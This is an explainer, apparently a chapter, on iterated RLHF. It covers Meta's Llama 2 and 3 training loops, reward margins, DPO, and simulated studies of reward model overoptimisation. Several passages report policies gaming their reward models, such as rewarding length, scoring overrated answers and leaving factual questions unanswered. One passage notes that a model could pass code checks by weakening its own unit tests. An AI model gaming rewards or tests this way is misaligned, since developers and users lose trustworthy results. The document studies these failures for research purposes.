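Meta also used the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference in the usual loss:

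$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Meta tested two sets of margins. The larger set used 3 for a significantly better answer, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for a near-tie. Suppose the reward model scores a significantly better answer 3 points above the other. Without a margin, the loss would be only 0.05, so training would hardly change the scores. With the margin, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

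The margin raised accuracy on pairs labelled "significantly better" from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it on near-ties from 54.5% to 54.3%. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point, to 62.9%. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Meta cautioned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. Score differences are harder to interpret under this loss, because a gap of 3 points no longer corresponds to a 95% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

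### Accuracy on close pairs

Meta held back 1,000 examples from each batch and measured how often its reward models agreed with the annotators at each strength of preference:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
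| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's preferred response 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time on near-ties, where chance is 50%. These accuracies correspond to about 0.29 and 0.006 bits of information about the annotator's choice, a roughly 46-fold difference.

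Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because annotators also agreed less often when the answers were similar. As in the earlier toy calculation, comparisons from a converging policy are better targeted but noisier.

This also makes a reward model's overall accuracy a poor measure of progress between rounds. If the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of pairs in an early batch, the helpfulness model's overall accuracy would be 70.2%. If a late batch reversed those shares, overall accuracy would drop to 61.7%, even with the model's accuracy at each rating unchanged. (The shares are invented.) This effect could explain some of the fall in accuracy that Anthropic measured on its online data.

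Meta argued that a reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. This is plausible early on, when a dozen candidates for one prompt range from poor to good. Accuracy on similar answers matters more later, when the reward model has to pick the best of several good ones. Meta found that accuracy was still rising as it added data and used larger reward models, so the comparisons were still useful.

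### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4 it used only rejection sampling. The latest 70-billion-parameter policy generated candidate answers, and Meta trained the next version on those the best available reward model scored highest. After that it added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampled model. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 steps. For the largest model, a step took about 330 seconds, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the largest model's selected answers rather than on their own samples.

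Every version started again from the base model's weights, so one version could influence the next only through the answers it wrote and the rankings people gave them.

Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt from a fixed policy and compares them, whereas PPO draws one answer per prompt from a policy that has just been updated. Meta pointed out that this difference shrinks when developers repeat rejection sampling in rounds, because the sampling policy then changes too, though less often than in PPO.

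Rejection sampling gains more when the candidates vary more. The temperature $T$ affects this variety through the probability of each next token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for token $i$. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution. If there are two possible tokens and the first has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, it has a probability of 84% at 1.3.

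The best sampling temperature shifted after training. When Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers from a policy trained with RLHF, the best answer scored highest at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as the policy changes. A team that kept its old temperature would find lower-scoring answers in each round and might wrongly conclude that the policy could not improve further.

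The loss of variety depended on the type of prompt. Researchers sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Trained policies still gave varied answers to requests such as writing a poem, but converged on one answer to factual questions even at high temperatures. Much of that convergence is desirable, since a question about a capital city has one correct answer. But if the policy settles on a wrong fact, annotators may never see the right one among the candidates.

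At each version, Meta first compared candidate policies using scores from its latest reward models, and it later checked major versions with human evaluators. According to the reward models, the chat policy passed a 50% win rate against ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Meta acknowledged that its reward models might favour its own policy, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. The lead was smaller in GPT-4's judgments, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

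The largest model did less well with human evaluators than in the automatic tests. Across about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, it beat ChatGPT on 36%, tied on 31.5% and lost on 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the human evaluation used different prompts and included no coding or reasoning. The human result also depended on the system prompt Meta gave ChatGPT. Without it, the Meta model's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. Still, we would expect a policy to score higher with a judge it has trained against than with human evaluators.

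Meta watched for overoptimisation with a second, more general reward model trained on public comparison data. Its scores hadn't diverged from those of the main reward models, and Meta suggested that updating the reward models in every round might be the reason. This agreement is weaker evidence against overoptimisation than it seems, because the main helpfulness model had also trained on some public comparisons. Meta also sampled from both the new policy and the previous one in the next week's annotation, which was a better safeguard. Annotators could then compare the two directly on new prompts, without extra annotation.

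### What V3 forgot

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before it. Overall quality kept improving, but some abilities got worse. For example, researchers reading the outputs noticed that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming poems.

From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training data. It reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but gives no figures for the loss or the recovery. It compares the change to earlier reinforcement learning research, including AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that trained against past versions of itself.

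The paper leaves the cause to future work. But V3 restarted from the base model rather than from V2, so its training couldn't have overwritten an ability in V2's weights. The ability must have been missing or rare in the answers that V3 learned from.

Rejection sampling should preserve an ability that the reward model scores highly. If half of a policy's poems rhyme and it generates ten for a prompt, at least one will almost certainly rhyme, and a reward model that gives rhyming poems higher scores will tend to select it. So the reward model probably gave rhyme too little weight, perhaps because few annotators had compared poems. In that case, nothing would correct the small losses in each round. If each version learned only 90% of an ability from its predecessor's answers, 73% would remain after three rounds. Adding samples from earlier versions to the training data interrupts this decline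 even if the reward model still gives rhyme too little weight.

Other teams saw related losses. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a model that had learned to call itself "ChatGLM" described itself as "an AI assistant" after RLHF. The team proposed adding a next-token prediction loss during reinforcement learning so that the policy would keep training on what the supervised stage had taught it. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that sampling from the current policy in rounds was far more efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint. When the researchers combined rejection sampling with methods against forgetting, they collected the best of 32 answers along the way and then trained the starting checkpoint on the whole collection, which is close to Meta's remedy.

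Lambert makes a broader claim in his newsletter, Interconnects, about "model collapse", a problem researchers had warned of in which models trained on model-written text get worse with each generation. He argues that this happens only in contrived settings where developers throw away the original data once they have generated new data. Meta seems to have made a mild version of that mistake with V3, though it had every reason to avoid it.

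### Llama 3's six rounds

For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on top of a pretrained checkpoint and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from the latest policy. It then fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and on other data, most of it also written by models, and finished with DPO. At each stage, Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

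In their course slides, Lambert and Timbers say the reward model is used here only to filter answers, with no online reinforcement learning. This limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. By the formula for best-of-N selection, picking the best of 30 answers moves the distribution by only 2.4 nats, and training can't push the policy further toward answers with inflated scores until the next round.

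The two answers in each comparison came from different models, whose training data and methods could differ. One of these models was a code specialist that Meta had made by continuing pretraining on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. Annotators comparing its answers saw better programs than the general model could write. After choosing an answer, they could edit it or ask the model to improve it. The edited version then ranked above both originals, so a ranking could include an answer better than any the policies had produced.

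Meta trained the reward model on every usable comparison collected so far, but used mostly the latest batches for DPO. A reward model has to judge answers of many kinds and qualities, so old comparisons still help it. DPO assumes that both answers in a pair came from the reference policy, so comparisons from several rounds ago fit it poorly.

For both purposes, Meta kept only pairs that annotators had rated significantly better or better. It also removed the margin from the reward model's loss because the benefit had diminished as the data grew. The two decisions are consistent, because the margin mainly served to separate strong preferences from weak ones, and the weak ones were gone. But it isn't clear that discarding them was right, since Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels helped their reward model a little, and Meta doesn't publish a comparison with and without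 near-ties. With over a million comparisons, Meta could perhaps do without some, but if near-ties become more common in each round, it would discard a growing share of its data.

Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of precise instruction-following. DPO brought a technical problem of its own. Its loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the first halves and the second falls to a quarter, the loss improves even though the policy has become less likely to write the good answer. Meta therefore added a second term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high probability:

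$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss for Llama 3. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so when they were included, the loss pushed their probabilities up and down at once, and the policy sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly.

Lambert thinks Meta chose DPO mainly for engineering reasons. He quotes a member of the Llama 3 team who said that the simple loop let groups working on code or mathematics proceed independently and feed their data into the same process. Lambert thinks that DPO is easier to scale but that methods like PPO can ultimately reach better results. He also suspects that the number of rounds reflects practical concerns, since vendors deliver rankings in batches and a developer would rather see small training runs succeed than depend on a single one.

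The loop amplified some flaws in the model's writing. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its model-written data, and it wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. It also scored examples for quality with both the reward model and an earlier Llama 3 checkpoint, and the two scores often disagreed. Meta kept examples that scored highly on either, because this found more of the good examples in its tests. However, it also meant that a bad answer could be kept if just one of its scores was too high.

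### Code and the need for an outside check

The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models improved considerably when Meta trained them on code written by a larger model. But training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code didn't help, and sometimes made it worse.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows why one should expect little from such training. Suppose a policy $\pi$ writes answers to a prompt $x$ and then learns to imitate all of them. At the start, the average direction of the update is

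$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The samples already follow the policy's own distribution, so they give it no reason to move, and any actual change comes from chance in the sample. A smaller model can still learn from them because its own distribution is different. Now suppose that a filter keeps only some answers, with $a(x,y)=1$ for those it keeps and 0 for the others. The average update becomes

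$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(x,y)\big]$$

which is the direction that raises the share of answers passing the filter. All of the improvement comes from the selection, and the policy gets better at whatever the filter tests. (Meta's case was not quite so clean, since it added general rules of good programming to the prompts, and a policy can learn to follow those rules unprompted.)

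For code, a computer can do much of the testing. Meta showed the model random snippets of real code and had it invent and solve programming problems inspired by them. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes) checked each solution. The model also wrote unit tests, which Meta ran with the solution in an isolated environment. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. Meta added only dialogues that passed every check to the training data and repeated the process over several rounds, producing about a million dialogues.

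Running the code is a much more independent check than the model's own assessment, because a program can look convincing and still crash. But the check isn't fully independent here, since the model wrote the unit tests and could change them after a failure, so it could pass by writing a weak test. Meta says that these methods approximate correctness but don't guarantee it. It also doesn't report how much the largest model gained from execution feedback alone, so the contrast with unfiltered self-training rests on Meta's account of what worked rather than on a published experiment.

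A strict filter can also make a model worse. Many of the coding answers from rejection sampling mixed prose with code fragments that couldn't run, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge them for correctness and style and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell because the filter disproportionately removed hard problems, since the model most often got those wrong. Meta recovered the lost performance by revising answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed. Without that correction, each round of a loop would train on easier problems than the last, even as the pass rate rose.

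Rejection sampling helped in some areas, but Meta saw no gains from it on its benchmarks for tool use, where the assistant calls a search engine or runs code. For these tasks, annotators compared single messages, choosing the better of two next steps and editing one if both were bad. This feedback showed which step went wrong, while a score for the whole conversation would not have.

### What later recipes kept

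In 2024, training in multiple rounds looked like a new standard. Lambert counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and he quoted Apple's description of improving data and models together "in a unified flywheel". In reports from 2025 and 2026, developers kept the repeated rounds more often than they kept the reward model as the judge of responses.

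Meta changed the order of its training steps with Llama 4, announced in April 2025. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public information, gives the new order as light supervised training, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta said, as quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that supervised training and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and becomes less accurate in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta used Llama models to tag easy examples, removed more than half of the supervised data, and chose harder prompts for reinforcement learning. For Behemoth, the largest model, *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* puts the share removed at 95%.

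The two main steps in Llama 3 therefore became brief, and online training, which Meta had dropped in 2024, became central again. Easy examples remained a concern, because when the policy always answers a prompt well, there is no basis for preferring one candidate over another.

Rejection sampling is still used, often with a reference answer in place of the reward model. *WebResearcher* (2025) trains a research agent only on long chains of steps whose final answer exactly matches the reference. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the current model writes five answers to each factual question, and one randomly chosen correct answer becomes a training example. The cycle repeats up to 15 times, three times as many rounds as Llama 2 had, and stops early if accuracy on held-out questions fails to improve for five rounds in a row. The rounds require no annotation, but the paper uses this method only as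 a baseline for reinforcement learning.

Human preferences still matter for requests without a reference answer, but training on them may come in a later phase. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one phase of reinforcement learning for reasoning and a second for human preferences and safety. Its system also separates writing answers, scoring them and updating the policy, so engineers can change one without rebuilding the others. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting human labels in batches in 2019 for much the same reason.

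Lambert's RLHF Book lists InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 as standard recipes on its contents page, and Llama 2's margin appears only among the variants of reward modelling. Meta used no data from its own users for Llama 2, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Llama 4 documentation that includes people's conversations with Meta AI in the training data. Meta later added users' reactions to the loop it used to improve its social chat characters.

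## A simulated loop in which the true reward is known

Anthropic and Meta could not directly measure how much their reward models overrated the answers they scored highest. An annotator's choice shows only which of two answers that person prefers, so a team needs many comparisons to estimate the quality of one policy, and many such estimates to track quality through a training run. In a simulation, a large reward model replaces the annotators. Its score is by definition the true quality, so researchers can obtain the true quality of any answer at any stage of training. They can also repeat the loop with one setting changed, which would be very expensive with human annotators.

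Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built the simulation that later studies have followed. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project served as the gold model, and its scores, the gold reward, were treated as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The team trained ordinary reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against those models. They set the scale so that the starting policy's average gold reward was zero.

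### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured progress by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, one for best-of-$n$ selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises and $\beta$ how soon the rise turns into a fall. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the prediction held. (The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

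To see the shape, take $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the reinforcement learning formula. These values are invented.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.01 |

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, here 7.4. The peak is broad, and the policy is within 0.05 of its best between 25 and 100 nats. But a developer with human annotators doesn't see this column, and can't tell from the reward model's score that the peak has passed.

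Part of the gap between the two scores comes from noise. Suppose the reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold reward's variance. Then two-thirds of any gain in the score is real, however hard one optimises. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

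Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion one and gained less, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Like early stopping, the KL penalty halted the policy at some point on the curve without raising the curve, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

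Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for similar gains, so the same distance in nats can correspond to different gains under different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

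### What the curve predicts for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run a loop, but they worked out what their formula implies for one. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ on a fresh curve, the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the invented constants, a single run to $d = 10$ yields a gold reward of 0.70. Four rounds of $d = 2.5$ cover the same distance but yield 2.08, because each round stays on the steep early part of its curve. The loss from noise is the same in both cases.

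The assumptions are optimistic. If each round ran to its own peak, the total gain would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the gain of one. The team noted that the formula could hold only up to some number of rounds and called for experiments to check it.

### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop itself. Their policy had 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open models. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. As gold model they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, which also supplied the instructions. Each round went as follows:

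1. The previous round's policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the supervised model does this.
2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers decide which comparisons to train on: the new ones, all of them, or a sample from every round.
4. They train a new reward model on those comparisons, always from the same initial checkpoint.
5. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
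6. They choose the weights from which the policy starts: the supervised model's, the last policy's, or a mixture.
7. They train the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps.

The experiments compare the options in steps 3, 5 and 6. Every 300 PPO steps, the team measured both scores on 2,000 instructions held back from training. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per variant, except for one variant with four seeds. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost 0.02 points of reward. This penalty barely constrained the policy, which makes overoptimisation easy to observe.

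After one round, gold reward collapsed at high KL divergence and was negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at those divergences, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. When all comparisons were pooled, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policy's gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant after four.

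The policy restarts from the supervised model each round, so $d$ returns to 0 and the distances don't add up. Its gains came from a better curve, because the reward model had improved. The formula from Gao and colleagues instead assumes that the curve stays fixed and the policy moves further along it. The gains may have shrunk because a reward model can only approach the gold model, so each round leaves less to correct.

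### Pooling or replacing the rankings

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on the pooled data had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while models trained on only the latest data or on a sample drawn equally from all rounds had each learned from 1,000. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the latest data alone, and requiring each prompt to appear exactly once in it made little difference.

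The results for the latest data alone are the most informative about the flywheel. In the first and fourth rounds, this variant used the same number of comparisons, the same judge and the same starting policy. Only the answers differed: the supervised model wrote them in the first round, and a trained policy wrote them in the fourth. Gold reward still improved considerably. This is a cleaner test than Anthropic's equal-size comparison of 2022, in which the workforce and the sources of the answers also changed, but this was the variant with only four seeds.

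Pooling's lead over the equal sample must instead come mostly from its larger number of comparisons, because both mix old and new answers in equal shares. Wolf and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend pooling, although training the reward model then takes more compute each round. A thousand comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. A company with a million comparisons would presumably lose less by discarding the oldest.

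The team didn't run one useful control, which was to train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's answers. This would have shown how much of the pooled loop's success a developer could get by buying all the labels at the start. They also didn't try Ackermann and colleagues' method of reweighting the old comparisons.

The restarts probably make old comparisons more useful, because the policy begins each round writing like the supervised model. A reward model trained only on the last policy's answers would have to score answers unlike its training data until the policy moved away from the supervised model's style.

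### Combining reward models

Developers could keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the reward models so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights into a single network. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using only the newest model. With 160 million, averaging scores and taking the lowest score improved the most, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as pooling the data.

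An earlier paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), had suggested a larger benefit. It studied a single round with groups of five reward models. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ selection. In PPO, these methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

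The two kinds of group differ in what their members were trained on. Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. Such models tend to disagree where the data are thin, so disagreement is a useful warning. In the simulated loop, each reward model was trained on data from a different round. The newest policy's answers are unlike anything the older models were trained on, so a low score from one of them may reflect only that gap in its training data. Larger models may generalise better from one round's answers to another's, which would explain why combining reward models helped more at 160 million parameters.

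Combining scores also makes PPO more expensive, because every reward model has to score every answer. Averaging the weights avoids this cost.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. When the team continued from the last policy, the new policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round, even though their reward models also trained on sampled comparisons.

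One reason is that long optimisation made the continuing policy's answers less varied, which left PPO little variation to learn from. The KL penalty does not fix this, because in each round it measures distance from that round's starting policy. If that policy is poor, the penalty still discourages moving away from it.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from weights partway between the last round's starting point and its result. Gold reward then rose steadily, and the larger reward model helped considerably. However, this method didn't catch up with restarting within four rounds, and the most badly overoptimised seeds never recovered.

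These results are limited evidence against continued training. Every round ran for 6,000 steps with almost no penalty, so the continuing policy inherited weights that were already well past their peak. The experiment shows that a badly degraded policy is hard to repair, but not what happens when developers stop near the peak and continue from there. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. Restarting also has a drawback, since each round can take the policy only as far as a single training run can. Anthropic and Meta had both accepted that limit in the loops described earlier.

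### What an average can hide

A reward model can have the right average score and still be wrong about the few answers it likes best. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold rewards. They rescaled both to mean zero and variance one, because differences of scale and offset don't affect which policy is best. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two sets of numbers are:

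$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(p,p')} + \overline{k(g,g')} - 2\,\overline{k(p,g)}, \qquad k(a,b) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are scores from the reward model, $g$ and $g'$ are gold rewards, and the bars denote averages over pairs. The function $k$ is 1 when its two inputs are equal and falls towards zero as they differ more, at a rate set by the width $\ell$. If the scores and gold rewards have the same distribution, scores resemble gold rewards as much as they resemble one another, and the result is zero.

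Suppose that half the gold rewards are 1 and half are −1, while the reward model gives a tenth of the answers a score of 3 and the rest a score of −1/3. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one, so comparing means and variances would show no difference. With $\ell = 1$, however, the squared MMD is 0.28. The reward model scores a small group of answers far above the rest, which the gold model does not, and PPO would push the policy towards those answers.

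In the loop, the MMD fell at first, as the policy began to write the kind of answers the reward model had trained on. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and rose fastest in the first. So even in later rounds, when the average scores were closer together, the reward model still scored the policy's more extreme behaviour inaccurately.

A low MMD doesn't guarantee a good reward model, though, because MMD compares the two sets of scores without checking which answer received which score. A reward model that ranked every answer backwards could have an MMD of zero if the scores were symmetric around their mean. In the fourth round, training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD, but pooling still led to more gold reward.

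### Later tests of the same claims

The steep collapse in these simulations is partly due to the weak KL penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters against fixed reward models, with a penalty coefficient of 0.005. Gold reward, averaged over two 8-billion-parameter gold models, levelled off and mostly stayed there, although between 41% and 66% of the rise in the reward model's score was not matched by a rise in gold reward. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward fell slightly after its peak. This fits Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, since a policy that stops near the curve's broad peak never reaches the decline that follows.

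The policies kept changing even while gold reward was flat. After training against a reward model built on Llama, the two policies left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The prompts used for training and for tracking gold reward rarely tested this. Wang and colleagues ran only one round, so their work doesn't show whether fresh rankings would have corrected the problem.

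A loop also isn't certain to settle down. Wolf and colleagues point out that it would settle if retraining the reward model, after the policy had optimised against it, produced the same reward model again. The known proof of convergence requires that a small change in the reward model change the policy's answers only slightly, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the standard loop can cause its own failure, which they call alignment collapse. Training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, whether they are good or overrated. Retraining the reward model corrects its mistakes in that region, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable.

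In the main demonstration, a toy problem, the policy picks a point in a ten-dimensional space. True quality is highest at one target point, and a small neural network learns to predict quality from the 50 most recent samples. The policy approaches the target and then drifts away. Training the network on the 500 most recent samples didn't reliably prevent this drift. Keeping every sample brought the policy close to the target, and a larger network largely fixed the problem even with only the 50 most recent.

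This result agrees with Wolf and colleagues about pooling and larger reward models. It also suggests that restarting the policy isn't always necessary, because the toy policy never restarted and the full history of comparisons was enough. The policy that failed in the language-model simulation also continued without restarting, but its reward model was trained on only a sample of the comparisons.

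There is much less evidence of collapse in real assistants. The mathematical argument assumes that the reward model's training loss is convex everywhere, with a single best solution, but the team found that this failed at all 81 points they tested in the toy simulation. They also ran a loop with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a frozen copy of Llama in place of human preferences. They compared the standard loop with a corrected one that lowers the scores of answers the reward model seems to overrate, based on how its predictions shifted at the last update. The corrected policy won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. This slight advantage doesn't show that the uncorrected loop had collapsed.

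### From small models to large assistants

The policy's small size is probably the least concern, since policy size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although they tried only two sizes. The size of the reward model matters more. When it increased from 70 to 160 million parameters, some ways of combining reward models worked nearly as well as pooling, so the weak results at the smaller size are not a good reason to rule out ensembles for a large assistant. The case for keeping old comparisons is stronger, since the benefit appeared at both sizes and in the toy example.

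The gold model always labels even the closest pairs correctly, which makes later rounds look easier than they are with human judges. Meta's annotators were less reliable on the near-ties in Llama 2's later batches, so a real loop may level off sooner than the simulated one did. Label noise can also change which method works. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, averaging the five reward models' scores no longer prevented overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ selection.

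The gold model's standard also never changes, which favours pooling, because an old comparison is as correct in the fourth round as when it was made. But when a company changes its instructions to annotators, as Anthropic did over evasive answers, pooling keeps comparisons made under the old standard, and a developer would have to relabel or drop them.

Most importantly, a policy in these simulations can't exploit errors in the gold model, because the gold model's score defines quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. In one of their examples, they asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to choose among its answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which got a much higher score from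 the reward model but a gold reward of only −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, so the simulation counts it as a better answer than the sponge.

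## An open recipe in which a fixed preference model replaces the annotators

Open-source developers can't afford annotators, so they replace them with a reward model, as researchers did in the simulations above to measure overoptimisation. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe for such a loop, with code, data and model weights, so that outsiders could reproduce what Anthropic and Meta had done with private data. The team, mostly from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, trained a reward model once on public comparisons, then used it without further updates to rank a policy's answers for three rounds.

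### Building the judge

The judge learned from ten public data sets with about 849,000 comparisons in total:

| Who or what made the judgements | Main data sets | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People | Anthropic's published comparisons, votes on Reddit comments, two smaller sets | 273,000 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | UltraFeedback (340,000), UltraInteract (162,000), four smaller sets | 576,000 |

The paper calls the judge an approximation of human feedback, but OpenAI's models supplied 68% of its training labels. In data sets with numerical ratings, the team dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings because such labels are noisy.

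Dong and colleagues trained two models to judge answers, both starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first was an ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time, and the second was a pairwise model, which takes two answers and predicts which is better. On the first version of RewardBench, the pairwise model was right on 94.7% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 86.4%. The differences in the other categories were much smaller.

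The team still chose the reward model for the loop. It needs only one score per answer, whereas comparing 16 answers in pairs can take up to 120 comparisons. A developer can also subtract a length penalty from a score, which was useful because early experiments had shown that the policy's answers were getting longer.

Using a learned judge makes sense only if its feedback can improve the policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy trained on the same data. They point to an earlier open model that improved with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters.

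### One round

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that the team had fine-tuned on public example answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (The paper also gives the number of answers as eight.)
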